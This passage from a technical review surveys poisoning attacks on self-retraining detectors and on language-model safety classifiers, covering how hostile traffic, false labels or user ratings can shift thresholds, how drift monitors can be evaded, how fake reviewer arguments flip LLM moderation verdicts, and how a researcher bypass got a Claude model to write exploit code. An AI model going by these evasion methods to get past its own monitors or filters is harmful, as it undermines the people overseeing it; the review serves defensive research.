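F-Secure then tested defenses with submissions from 3,149 computers, one of them hostile. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) reports that giving every computer equal weight did not stop the direct attack, and neither did discarding the highest 10% of the counts for each pair. The 10% cut failed because at most five honest computers had reported any of the target pairs, and 10% of six counts is less than one. Discarding the highest half of the counts worked, as did taking the median.

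But if five honest computers report a pair, six hostile ones can control the median, even though they make up only 0.2% of all customers. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, found that spreading the attack over a few computers completely defeats this kind of defense. The robust methods also made the detector much worse at its normal job because the computers differed so much.

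Marchal and colleagues had more success with a second detector, which compares each submission with harmless ones and discards those with too many low-scoring launches. In one experiment, they set it to treat 5% of its training examples as outliers. At that rate, it would discard about 160 honest submissions a day from a population of this size. The second detector also adds a threshold that somebody has to maintain as the computers' behavior changes.

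### Poisoning a plant that reacts

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) examines poisoning attacks on detectors that guard industrial plants. These detectors often use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. The network reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error suggests that something is wrong. It periodically retrains on new readings. Kravchik and Shabtai could poison such a detector only for a limited range of attacks. On recordings from a water treatment testbed, the detector still caught all ten attacks they tried to hide by poisoning.

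This is surprising because the attacker had so much information. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the attacker knows the network's design, its settings and when it retrains, and can falsify readings from some sensors. For example, the attacker might want to report a low water level while a tank overflows.

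The software retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, so an attacker's false readings must get past the current detector. The retrained detector must also keep accepting normal readings, because many false alarms would reveal the attack. A detector that models many sensors together is harder to attack, because a false water level has to fit the readings from the pumps and valves.

The plant also reacts to false readings. If a sensor falsely reports a falling water level, the controller may open a valve, and the other sensors then register the change. Such reactions can make the poison easier to detect or less effective. Recorded data can't react this way, so Kravchik and colleagues ran one of their attacks in a simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. They demonstrated working attacks, so retraining on plant data isn't safe in general, but they also stress that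 it is difficult to poison a process that a controller is steering.

The choice of detector may explain part of the difference from the backbone experiments. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* compares an autoencoder that retrains on its own traffic with a PCA detector, and finds that poisoned data degraded the autoencoder less.

### Models that adapt to each batch of images

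In test-time adaptation, which goes further than periodic retraining, an image classifier updates itself on the unlabelled images that users submit, for example to cope with fog or a blurry lens. The simplest method, TENT, adjusts the network so that its predictions become more confident. Earlier studies had concluded that test-time adaptation was extremely vulnerable to poisoning. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) objected in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that those studies had made the attacker too powerful. In one, the attacker could read the network's current settings and see other users' images. In another, the attacker submitted all the poisoned images before any honest user submitted one.

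Su and colleagues let the attacker know only the original network and the answers to the attacker's own queries, and mixed the attacker's images with those of other users. They tested seven adaptation methods on a standard set of corrupted photographs in ten classes. Without an attack, the average error on honest users' images was 18.3%. The two earlier attacks, modified to obey the new limits, raised it only to 20.1% and 21.7%.

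Stronger attacks designed within the same limits raised the average to about 36%, but the results differed greatly between methods. TENT's error rose from 19.7% to 73.9%, while that of CoTTA, a more cautious method, rose from 16.5% to at most 18.3% under any attack spread evenly over the stream. So the paper's conclusion that adaptation is "more robust than previously believed" holds for some methods but not for TENT.

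Hiding the network's current settings gave almost no protection. The attacker trained a copy to imitate the network's answers, and attacks designed on the copy damaged TENT as much as attacks designed on the real network. Concentrating the hostile images in bursts, rather than spreading them evenly, added less than one percentage point to the average error.

Su and colleagues also added defenses to the simplest method one at a time. The table gives the error on benign images under two attacks, one using images that leave the network uncertain and the other using images it confidently misclassifies.

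| Defenses in use | Uncertain images | Confident mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Learning only from confident predictions | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| The same, plus altered copies of each image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| The same, plus a slowly moving average of the network | 19.8% | 20.2% |

The confidence rule works like a fixed range of allowed scores. It keeps out the uncertain images but helps much less against images designed to satisfy it. The moving average resembles a small step size because it changes by only 0.1% per update. With all three defenses, the error was almost as low as it was without an attack.

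In *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), Iftee, Hasan and colleagues describe a poisoning attack on devices that each adapt to their own images and regularly combine their neural networks. The attacker controls one device and sees only the combined network, but can still reduce accuracy on the others.

### Attackers who change their methods

*Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Rivas and Piplai, 2026) examines whether several attackers with different methods can gradually weaken a detector that retrains after each attack. Rivas and Piplai trained software attackers to disguise malicious network packets and rewarded each one for fooling the detector and for differing from the others. After every attack, a software defender chose one of four ways to retrain the detector, some of which relied on labels from human analysts.

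The percentages below are the classifier's accuracy in the main experiment.

| Attacker | Before the attack | Right after it | Mixed old and new traffic | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.0 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 98.5 |
| Second | 96.2 | 34.8 | 60.4 | 92.2 |
| Third | 99.5 | 7.4 | 56.4 | 88.0 |
| Fourth | 94.5 | 4.3 | 44.7 | 92.4 |

In Rivas and Piplai's other experiment, the same attacker struck three times in a row, and accuracy fell to 88.8%, 31.5% and 4.8%, almost exactly as it had with three different attackers. This casts doubt on their conclusion that retraining prepares the classifier only for the previous attack method and leaves it exposed to the next. Something about repeated rounds seems to help the attacker, but these results don't show that changing methods does.

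The attackers also changed each number describing a packet by up to 0.25. Nobody checked whether a real packet could produce the altered numbers, whereas Kloft and Laskov had to build working web requests. The retrained classifier recovered most of its accuracy each time, so the attacks are closer to repeated evasion than to poisoning.

### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the attacker knew | What the attacker controlled | Duration | Result |
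|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Nothing, one link or all traffic | Chaff adding 10% to traffic | One training period, or longer with less chaff | Miss rate up sevenfold |
| Nelson and colleagues | Common words | 1% of messages | One retraining | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | The detector's data | 0.04% of launches | One day | Target two categories less suspicious |
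| Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee | Nothing about the detector | 30% of meters | One month | Both thresholds wider |
| Kravchik and Shabtai | The whole detector | Some sensors | Repeated retraining | All ten testbed attacks still caught |
| Su and colleagues | The original network | Part of the image stream | Throughout the test | Error of TENT up from 20% to 74% |

How much an attacker knows about a detector explains surprisingly little about whether the attack succeeds. An attacker with a list of common words disabled a spam filter, but one who knew everything about a plant's detector mostly failed.

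The attacker's share of the data is hard to compare across studies because each study counts something different. In the spam experiment, attack messages that made up 2% of the mail contained 86% of the words, and the filter learns from words. The 9,047 invented launches were a tiny part of F-Secure's total, but fewer than 230 real launches had scored below the target pair, so the attacker supplied about 98% of the data in the region that determined the pair's category. Neither result contradicts the proofs in which honest data limit an attacker's influence, because little of the data that determined each outcome was honest.

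How quickly an attack can work depends mainly on what the software accepts for training. SpamBayes and F-Secure's server accepted everything, so one update was enough. An attacker has to proceed gradually if the software rejects unusual data, as in the plant, or if a person might notice a sudden change, as on the backbone.

The studies also differ in how much an operator would lose by not adapting at all. A spam filter frozen before the dictionary attack would have escaped it and lost nothing, since the experiment didn't include any later change in honest mail. Su and colleagues did measure the loss. On the photographs in ten classes, the network without adaptation had an error of 43.8%, compared with an average of 36.3% for the seven adaptive methods under the strongest attack. On a larger collection with 1,000 classes, the average error was 68% with adaptation under attack and 82% without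 adaptation. But on a set with 100 classes, it was 54% with adaptation under attack and 46% without, so an operator who expected this attack would have done better on average to leave that network alone.

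## Experiments on safety classifiers for language models

Research on safety classifiers for language models has mostly examined how a filter can detect changes in its traffic and how it should respond. Few experiments include an attacker who tries to exploit that response. Experiments without an attacker still show several ways an adaptive filter can fail.

### Comparing live scores with a frozen reference

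Leong tested a monitor that compares a sliding window of a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen set of reference scores. For every possible cut-off, the monitor calculates the difference between the share of scores below it in the window and the share below it in the reference. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.3 but only 60% of the latest 100 are, the statistic is at least 0.30.

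The monitor raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a limit. To set the limit, Leong ran 50 streams of ordinary traffic, recorded the largest value in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values. This controls false alarms only for streams of about the same length, because a monitor that runs longer has more chances to raise one. Staying valid under continuous checking requires a different kind of test.

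The main experiment had 800 runs, one for each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests rewritten in Singlish, or known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The monitor raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counted only 694 of them, or 86.8%, as successes. In the other 106, the alarm came before the shift, or the monitor also raised one on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 inputs, by which time shifted prompts filled about 40% of the window. The average varied by classifier and shift, from 24 to 94 inputs.

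These shifts were easy to detect because the traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful in one step. In simulations where only part of the traffic changed, the monitor needed a change in 20% of inputs to detect at least 80% of the shifts. When 12% of inputs changed, it detected 55% of the shifts, after an average of 1,421 inputs.

An attacker can stay below the limit by keeping their share of the traffic small. If a share ν of the window is hostile and the rest still follows the reference, the statistic can't exceed ν except by chance, whatever the attacker sends. The limits in two of Leong's setups were 0.19 and 0.29. A flood making up 5% of traffic would keep the statistic far below both, although the same flood raised τ from 0.25 to 0.75 in the example of a filter that blocks scores three standard deviations above the average. A frozen reference prevents the attacker from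 moving the monitor, but the monitor may still fail to detect an attack that is moving the threshold. With a window and a reference of 10,000 scores each, the monitor could probably detect a 5% flood, but this would take several days on a forum with 1,000 comments a day.

Leong also tried a cumulative sum, which adds up small departures from the reference until they are large enough to notice. In simulation, it detected a change in 4% of inputs after about 930 inputs. But on more varied harmless traffic, one run produced false alarms almost every time and another only 6.6% of the time. The cause of the difference is unknown.

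The original monitor also raised more false alarms on varied traffic. With one classifier, Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture of general requests, code, creative writing and longer conversations, and the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Even this test left out the hardest cases, because Leong first removed every prompt that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts.

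An operator who resets the limit on live traffic must assume that nobody is attacking at the time. For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference, which follows legitimate changes in traffic. But an attacker could move a rolling reference slowly, as Kloft and Laskov's attacker moved the center, so it would lose the main advantage of a frozen reference.

The monitor can also miss a successful evasion attack. Prompts disguised to fool one classifier received scores like those of harmless prompts, and the monitor for that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier helped. Of 49 attack prompts that the first classifier scored as safe, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, gave a conspicuously different score to 37, and another classifier did so for 46. In a separate test, an attacker with full access to two related classifiers tried to fool both at once and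 succeeded with six of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe.

### When scores lose their meaning

The classifier can also change while the traffic stays the same. Many safety classifiers take as input embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a text. If the operator updates the language model, the embeddings change, and the classifier may no longer classify them correctly.

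*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated such updates by adding random noise to the embeddings of comments from news sites. Without noise, the classifier scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one between 85% and 90% of the time. With noise, this fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. Noise moves scores up or down at random but leaves many of them far from the middle, so they still look confident.

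The formula in the paper's appendix adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates of an embedding of length 1. The resulting noise vector is about 0.6 long and turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The paper describes noise of this size as a rotation of only about one degree. If that were correct, almost any update could ruin a classifier.

Sahoo and colleagues also report near-random performance after adding the same vector to every embedding, which is harder to explain. With the simple linear classifier they used, this should shift all scores by about the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged. They did not test real model updates, and they list the size of real changes as an open question.

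The finding about confidence doesn't depend on the size of the rotation, though. After such a failure, an adaptive threshold that blocks the top 1% of recent scores would still block 1% of inputs, but those inputs would be almost a random sample. The operator would need fresh labels after each update to notice this, as the paper recommends.

Scores can also be missing. Some operators use reasoning models, which generate hidden text before answering, to rate the danger of each input. If the software cuts the model off too early, the answer is empty, and the software may record a default score. Leong found that with a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), OpenAI's o3 returned no valid scores for 100 inputs. With 46 tokens, o3 rated half of the harmless inputs, but it needed 117 to rate half of the harmful inputs with attack text added. An adaptive filter that stored the defaults would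 adjust τ to scores that don't measure the inputs' danger, and under a tight limit most of those defaults could come from attacks.

### Recalibrating without new labels

After an alarm, Leong's system is meant to adjust its decisions to the new traffic without new labels. It uses 300 old inputs with known labels and gives more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. To measure the resemblance, it trains a simple classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using the safety classifier's internal representation of each. It keeps every weight between 0.1 and 10.

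For three of the four safety classifiers, this weighting step failed without producing an error. Each representation contains 768 to 4,096 numbers, so with only a few hundred examples the simple classifier could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly. Every old input therefore looked completely unlike the new ones and received the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the system continued almost as if nothing had changed.

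A control test suggests that the simple classifier had partly memorized its examples. Leong split ordinary inputs at random into two groups with no real difference between them. For one safety classifier, the simple classifier still sorted 94% of its training examples correctly, but did no better than chance on other examples.

Compressing each representation to 32 numbers fixed the weighting step in two tests with jailbreaks. The system's answer was meant to include the correct label 90% of the time. Compression raised the actual rate from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both classifiers.

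The gain may be less useful than it looks. An answer that lists both "harmful" and "harmless" always includes the correct label, and Leong did not measure how often the repaired system gave that answer. The old inputs were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test changed both the wording and the share of harmful inputs at once.

### Testing an update before accepting it

Sandoval and Topcu do use new labels, and they test each update before it takes effect. They leave the safety classifier as it is and add a small layer that estimates, from the classifier's internal state, how likely each verdict is to be wrong. If the estimate is above one half, the layer reverses the verdict. When traffic changes, an update to the layer has to pass through a gate:

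1. A monitor raises an alarm when verdicts that are likely to be wrong become more common.
2. The operator obtains labels for 300 fresh items and refits the layer.
3. The software tests the new version on 300 other labeled items from the same mixture of traffic.
4. It accepts the update if recall, the share of harmful items caught, is at most 5 percentage points below its value before the change, and the false-alarm rate φ is at most 5 points above.
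5. If the update fails, the operator obtains another 300 labels and tries again. After four failures, the operator retrains the classifier itself.

They added harmful material from ten categories to recorded traffic, one category at a time, and repeated this ten times for each. An update passed the gate in 79 of the 100 cases, including 64 at the first attempt. When they allowed as many labels as the dataset could supply, an update passed in 87.

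An update could pass the gate with little or no improvement in recall. Among the 79 accepted updates, recall rose in 44, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. The median improvement was 1.4 points. In the 35 cases where recall didn't rise, the old version must already have met the recall limit on the same test items.

Testing on 300 items was also imprecise, with a standard error of 3 to 7 points in measured recall. If the standard error is 5 points, an update whose true recall has fallen by 10 points still passes about one time in six. The gate can reject good updates too. In one case where no update had passed, the unchanged classifier with a refitted layer met both limits on a larger set of 2,820 items.

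An operator who compares each update with the previous version, rather than with a fixed standard, could accept four consecutive updates that each lose 5 points, for a total loss of 20 points.

The result most relevant to a patient attacker comes from five chains of consecutive campaigns. After each accepted update, Sandoval and Topcu added the latest harmful category to the monitor's picture of normal traffic, in the proportion it had reached when the alarm went off. In the longest chain, harmful categories eventually made up more than half of that picture. Two of the five chains ended with a campaign that raised no alarm, although the same monitor had detected all ten categories when each arrived in clean traffic. There was no audit without an alarm, so the amount of harm these two campaigns did is unknown.

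The campaigns were not designed to hide one another, but an attacker who knew about the updates could choose their order and start with harmful material that mattered less. Even a detected campaign can run for some time before the alarm. When a category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero, the typical alarm came at a share of 11.5%, after about 420 items from that category had arrived. A more sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms, which already occurred in 14 of 90 clean streams.

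### Choosing what to learn from

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrains a toxicity classifier and re-tunes its blocking threshold. Five kinds of monitor track changes in general wording, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity scores, and the number of toxic comments it misses. An alarm from any monitor starts an update.

In a test on news comments from different years, only the monitors for identity attacks and missed toxic comments raised an alarm, and both relied on human annotations. None of the monitors that needed no annotations detected a change, which is discouraging for operators who can't label their traffic quickly.

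For each update, the system selects 800 recent labeled comments. Most are toxic comments with low scores, harmless comments with high scores, or comments the classifier is uncertain about. After retraining the classifier, the system looks for thresholds that catch at least 85% of the toxic comments in a separate labeled sample and picks the one with the best overall balance of errors.

| Test | Recall without update | Random selection | Selected hard cases |
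|---|---|---|---|
| News comments from a later year | 84.5% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Hate speech written to fool classifiers | 71.1% | 81.7% | 85.2% |

The advantage over random selection is uncertain because two of the reported measures conflict. For random selection, Xin and colleagues report a recall of 85.0% and misses equal to 5.0% of all news comments in the test. Half of the comments were toxic, so a recall of 85.0% should leave 7.5% as misses. If the 5.0% figure is right, random selection had a recall of about 90% and did better than the selected cases. The figures for the second test have the same problem.

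The higher recall on hate speech also meant more false alarms for harmless users. The reported accuracy implies that the false-alarm rate rose from about 63% to 71%, while on the news comments it stayed near 21%.

These tests did not include an attacker, but the selection rule would help one who could submit false labels. A harmless comment falsely labeled as toxic usually has a low score, so the rule is likely to select it. If 100 of 10,000 recent comments carried such labels, a random sample of 800 would include about eight of them. The rule reserves 280 places for the lowest-scoring comments labeled as toxic, and the falsely labeled ones could fill more than a third of those places.

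Blatant comments with correct labels could also loosen the re-tuned threshold, just as easy catches loosen one that follows error reports.

An attacker might choose when the system updates. The uncertainty monitor raises an alarm when average uncertainty rises by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If ordinary comments have an average uncertainty of 0.3, an attacker can trigger the alarm by submitting enough comments that the classifier scores near 0.5 to make up 5% of the traffic.

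Other systems retrain the whole filter. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats unfamiliar prompts as possible new attacks and learns from them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that continuous learning was very effective as jailbreaks changed. The system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) is more cautious, starting an update only after somebody has confirmed a failure and sending the update back for repair if it fails validation.

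### Ratings and reviews from dishonest people

All of these safeguards depend on correct labels. The proofs that cover false error reports assume a certain number of them, and two recent studies show how ordinary participants could produce such reports.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied language models that learn from users' positive and negative ratings. One user who rewarded false answers could change the model for everyone. When 200 of 2,000 ratings came from the attacker, the model's preference for a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% in multiple-choice questions. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 hostile ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the share of false answers from 34% to 73%. The effect depended much more on the number of hostile ratings than on their share.

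The attack was weaker in other settings. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks, but when researchers asked it openly about the invented animal, it mostly gave its original answer. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. With another common training method, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the main result, but that comparison is hard to accept.

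Honest ratings probably gave so little protection because they concerned other subjects. Nobody but the attacker was rating answers about the invented animal, so no honest ratings countered the false ones. With a single threshold, every honest report moves the same τ, whatever its subject. But a filter with a separate threshold for each kind of harm would be more vulnerable, because an attacker could supply most of the reports in a rare category.

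The second study concerns the people who review a filter's decisions. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether posts were hateful, then gave them a false argument from a supposed reviewer for the opposite verdict. The table shows each model's share of correct verdicts on one collection of social media posts, before and after it received the type of argument that lowered its accuracy most.

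| Model | All posts | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84% → 63% | 78% → 56% | 90% → 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85% → 44% | 89% → 54% | 80% → 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% → 22% | 85% → 38% | 67% → 6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78% → 45% | 65% → 60% | 91% → 30% |

Most models were easier to push into labeling harmless posts hateful than into labeling hateful posts harmless, though one version of Llama showed the opposite pattern. Defenses helped only partly. Adding an honest reviewer's argument before the false one raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 22% to 54%, but mainly because the model then labeled almost everything hateful, classifying nearly all the hateful posts correctly but only 8% of the harmless ones. Asking it afterwards for an independent assessment raised accuracy to 44%, with more even results across hateful and harmless posts.

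No filter learned from the verdicts in this experiment, but an operator could use such verdicts as error reports to adjust one. The false arguments reduced GPT-5.1's correct verdicts on hateful posts by 28%. If they hid 28% of a filter's misses and left the other reports true, the earlier formulas suggest that a target miss rate of 10% would produce a true rate of 13% or 14%.

Errors about harmless posts would be worse. In the forum example, mislabeling 1% of harmless comments as toxic made the filter block about 39% of them. GPT-5.1 mislabeled 10% of the harmless posts before the attack and 29% after it. The posts in this collection are harder to judge than most forum comments, but an operator would still need much more accurate verdicts before using them to adjust a threshold.

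### The missing experiment

In a complete attack on an adaptive threshold, an attacker gets hostile inputs or false reports into an update, uses them to move τ, and exploits the new τ before the operator notices. The false reviewer arguments resemble the first step, but no threshold depended on them. Xin and colleagues moved a threshold, but no attacker was involved. The campaigns that escaped Sandoval and Topcu's monitor were not trying to escape it.

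None of these studies attacks the threshold of a language-model filter while the threshold is adapting. *Rapid Poison* (2026) comes closest. It attacks a safety classifier through the process that retrains it on new threats, but the attacks change the classifier rather than a threshold.

The complete attack has worked elsewhere, in F-Secure's experiment with thresholds shared by many computers. A similar test on a toxicity filter would need little new setup, because DriftGuard already re-tunes its threshold on recent labeled comments. Researchers could add blatantly toxic comments or false labels to that sample and measure what gets through after the next update.

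## What is known from services in operation

Spammers have tried to retrain Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on Google's experience, says that some of the most advanced spam groups did this regularly and on a massive scale. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

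Such a report counts as a wrongful block, so it pushes a filter to loosen. Twelve in a row were enough to switch off the filter described earlier, which aims for at most 10% wrongful blocks. Gmail's filter is presumably much harder to loosen, because it combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other techniques. The spammers targeted a trained model, and Bursztein doesn't mention any change in a threshold. The overview also doesn't give the number of false reports or the amount of spam they let through, so it's unclear whether the reports changed the model at all.

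Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need 1,000 accounts to file 10,000 false reports. But Bursztein also says that limiting how often each account can act has led to a busy black market in accounts and IP addresses, so this defense mainly makes the attack more expensive. A retrained filter should also pass a test on a fixed "golden" collection of attacks and normal content before it goes live.

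### Mass reporting

False reports can also harm people without changing any filter. Meta defines mass reporting as coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down, usually to silence someone. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes one such network in Vietnam, which Meta removed. The network used mostly real and duplicate accounts to file hundreds or thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Some members also set up fake accounts that impersonated a target, then reported the target's real account as the fake one.

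A Bolivian network linked to the government and its party combined fake accounts with mass reporting of opposition figures, according to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023). In *Threat disruptions*, Meta reported removing more than 200 hostile networks between 2017 and December 2022. That total also includes covert influence operations, spying and harassment, so it doesn't show how common mass reporting is.

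In both countries the attackers wanted to change decisions about particular people, whether a reviewer or a program made those decisions. False reports could still have a lasting effect on the filter, because Meta's software learns from reviewers' decisions and a reviewer who believes a false report may supply a false label. The disclosures contain no evidence that this happened.

Meta has also begun to use more advanced AI systems for enforcement, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If these systems take over some of the reviewing, mass reporters will have to persuade a language model instead of a person. The laboratory study of false arguments suggests that this may not be difficult.

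App store ratings have a similar problem. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. Bursztein advises never letting feedback lead directly to a penalty, and first checking whether it is authentic.

### Staff as a slow update rule

Staff who retune a filter by hand do what an update rule does automatically. They tend to loosen it after complaints about wrongful blocks and tighten it after finding misuse. They act less often than software does, but one decision can change the filter much more. Meta has both loosened and tightened its filters since 2023.

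Meta's published error rates are weak evidence about such changes. The company estimates that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people post in a quarter. Since most posts are harmless, this is roughly an upper limit on φ. Even so, 0.1% of 200 billion items would be 200 million mistakes. Meta reported that the number of false positives more than doubled in the last quarter of 2025. A lower threshold could cause such a rise, but so could a new classifier, more enforcement or a wave of false reports.

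### The safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic has published several changes, with their dates, to the safeguards of one language model, Claude Fable 5. When the model launched on June 9, 2026, classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). Flagged requests went to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had made the classifiers strict on purpose, and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

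An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of production traffic, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes as high enough to limit that system's deployment. This figure may not be comparable with the 5%, because the two may count different things. If the 0.38% refers to single requests and a typical session contains ten, about 3.7% of sessions would include at least one refusal.

Anthropic's first reversal came within two days. Fable 5 also had safeguards against some requests about developing advanced language models, and these acted without notifying the user. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on June 11, the company explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so they have to be more robust, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users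 might see more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. Making the safeguards visible therefore probably also made them stricter.

The next change came after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. By June 30 the company had trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but the announcement doesn't give a rate.

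Anthropic tightened a deployed language-model filter by changing its classifier after outsiders correctly reported a miss. The company did not mention a threshold. It considered the miss minor because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

A hostile group might submit a steady supply of trivial bypasses, hoping each would make the filter a little stricter. A severity scale that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could help. It rates a bypass by how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Giving trivial bypasses less weight would have much the same effect as using a smaller step size for them.

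By contrast, Anthropic narrowed its biology safeguards. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks (switches to a less capable model). The company had planned to narrow these safeguards from the start, so complaints can't fully explain the change.

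Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but its announcement includes no miss rate. If five of every 100 earlier fallbacks involved dangerous requests, the 15 left after an 85% reduction could include all five or none. Anthropic attributes the reduction to a classifier that makes finer distinctions, but doesn't say whether it also changed the cut-off on the classifier's scores.

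Anthropic's definition of "false positive" changes between announcements. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In its June and August announcements, it counted these blocks as false positives. For the later Fable 5.1, it widened the margin for cybersecurity but reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. This time it defined them as uses the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests inside the margin. The false-alarm rate φ could therefore have risen while the reported number of false positives fell.

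### User reports and individual sensitivity

Users of Fable 5 can report wrongful blocks, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that these reports help narrow the safeguards. People could also submit false reports, but a report can change the filter only through staff and retraining.

Anthropic charges for some refusals in order to disrupt "coordinated attacks on our safeguards", according to the same help page. The charge applies when the classifiers for biology, distillation or language-model development block a request before the model has answered. Anthropic chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked prompts of 100 tokens each would cost about $10. That would hardly deter a serious attacker, although long prompts or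 millions of attempts would cost much more.

Another Anthropic feature comes close to an adaptive threshold for each user. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily make its detection more sensitive for people who repeatedly violate its policies, and may undo this after a period with few or no violations. If this works through a cut-off, repeated violations can lower τ for that user, and τ can rise again once violations become rare or stop.

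Separate settings keep an attacker from moving the filter for everyone. An attacker who behaves well can only return to normal sensitivity, which a new account might provide sooner. Fable 5's classifiers also check web pages and files that the model reads, which may be a weakness. An attacker could plant text there that triggers blocks in another person's conversation. If Anthropic counts those blocks as violations, the attacker could tighten the filter for a chosen victim, but the two help pages don't specify whether it does.

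### Why a successful attack could stay hidden

None of these disclosures from Google, Meta and Anthropic shows hostile traffic dragging the safety threshold of a language model.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a hypothetical case of "feedback gaming" that comes close to an attack on a self-adjusting threshold. An attacker's automated accounts send borderline requests to an application that adapts to user ratings. They reward permissive answers and penalize refusals until the application answers a dangerous request that it should have refused. The attack changes how the application behaves, but it doesn't move a threshold.

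The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Google noticed the campaigns against Gmail because they were large. A spammer who filed a few false reports a day for a year might never have appeared on its chart. Companies also choose which attacks to disclose, and successful ones are more embarrassing to admit.

Misuse can escape existing monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation after it responds. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified and helped the company improve its other classifiers. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% doesn't account for misuse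 that both missed.

Operators can also leave gaps in their own safeguards for a long time. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. A gradual shift in a threshold would be harder to spot than a classifier that isn't running.

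Ordinary changes can look like an attack. If complaints about wrongful blocks double in a month, the cause may be a stricter classifier, a new group of users with unusual but harmless requests, or a coordinated campaign. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the scores, the history of τ and the accounts behind the complaints. Operators seldom publish even their thresholds or update rules, and they have a security reason not to. Bursztein advises them to minimize the feedback attackers get, including confidence values.

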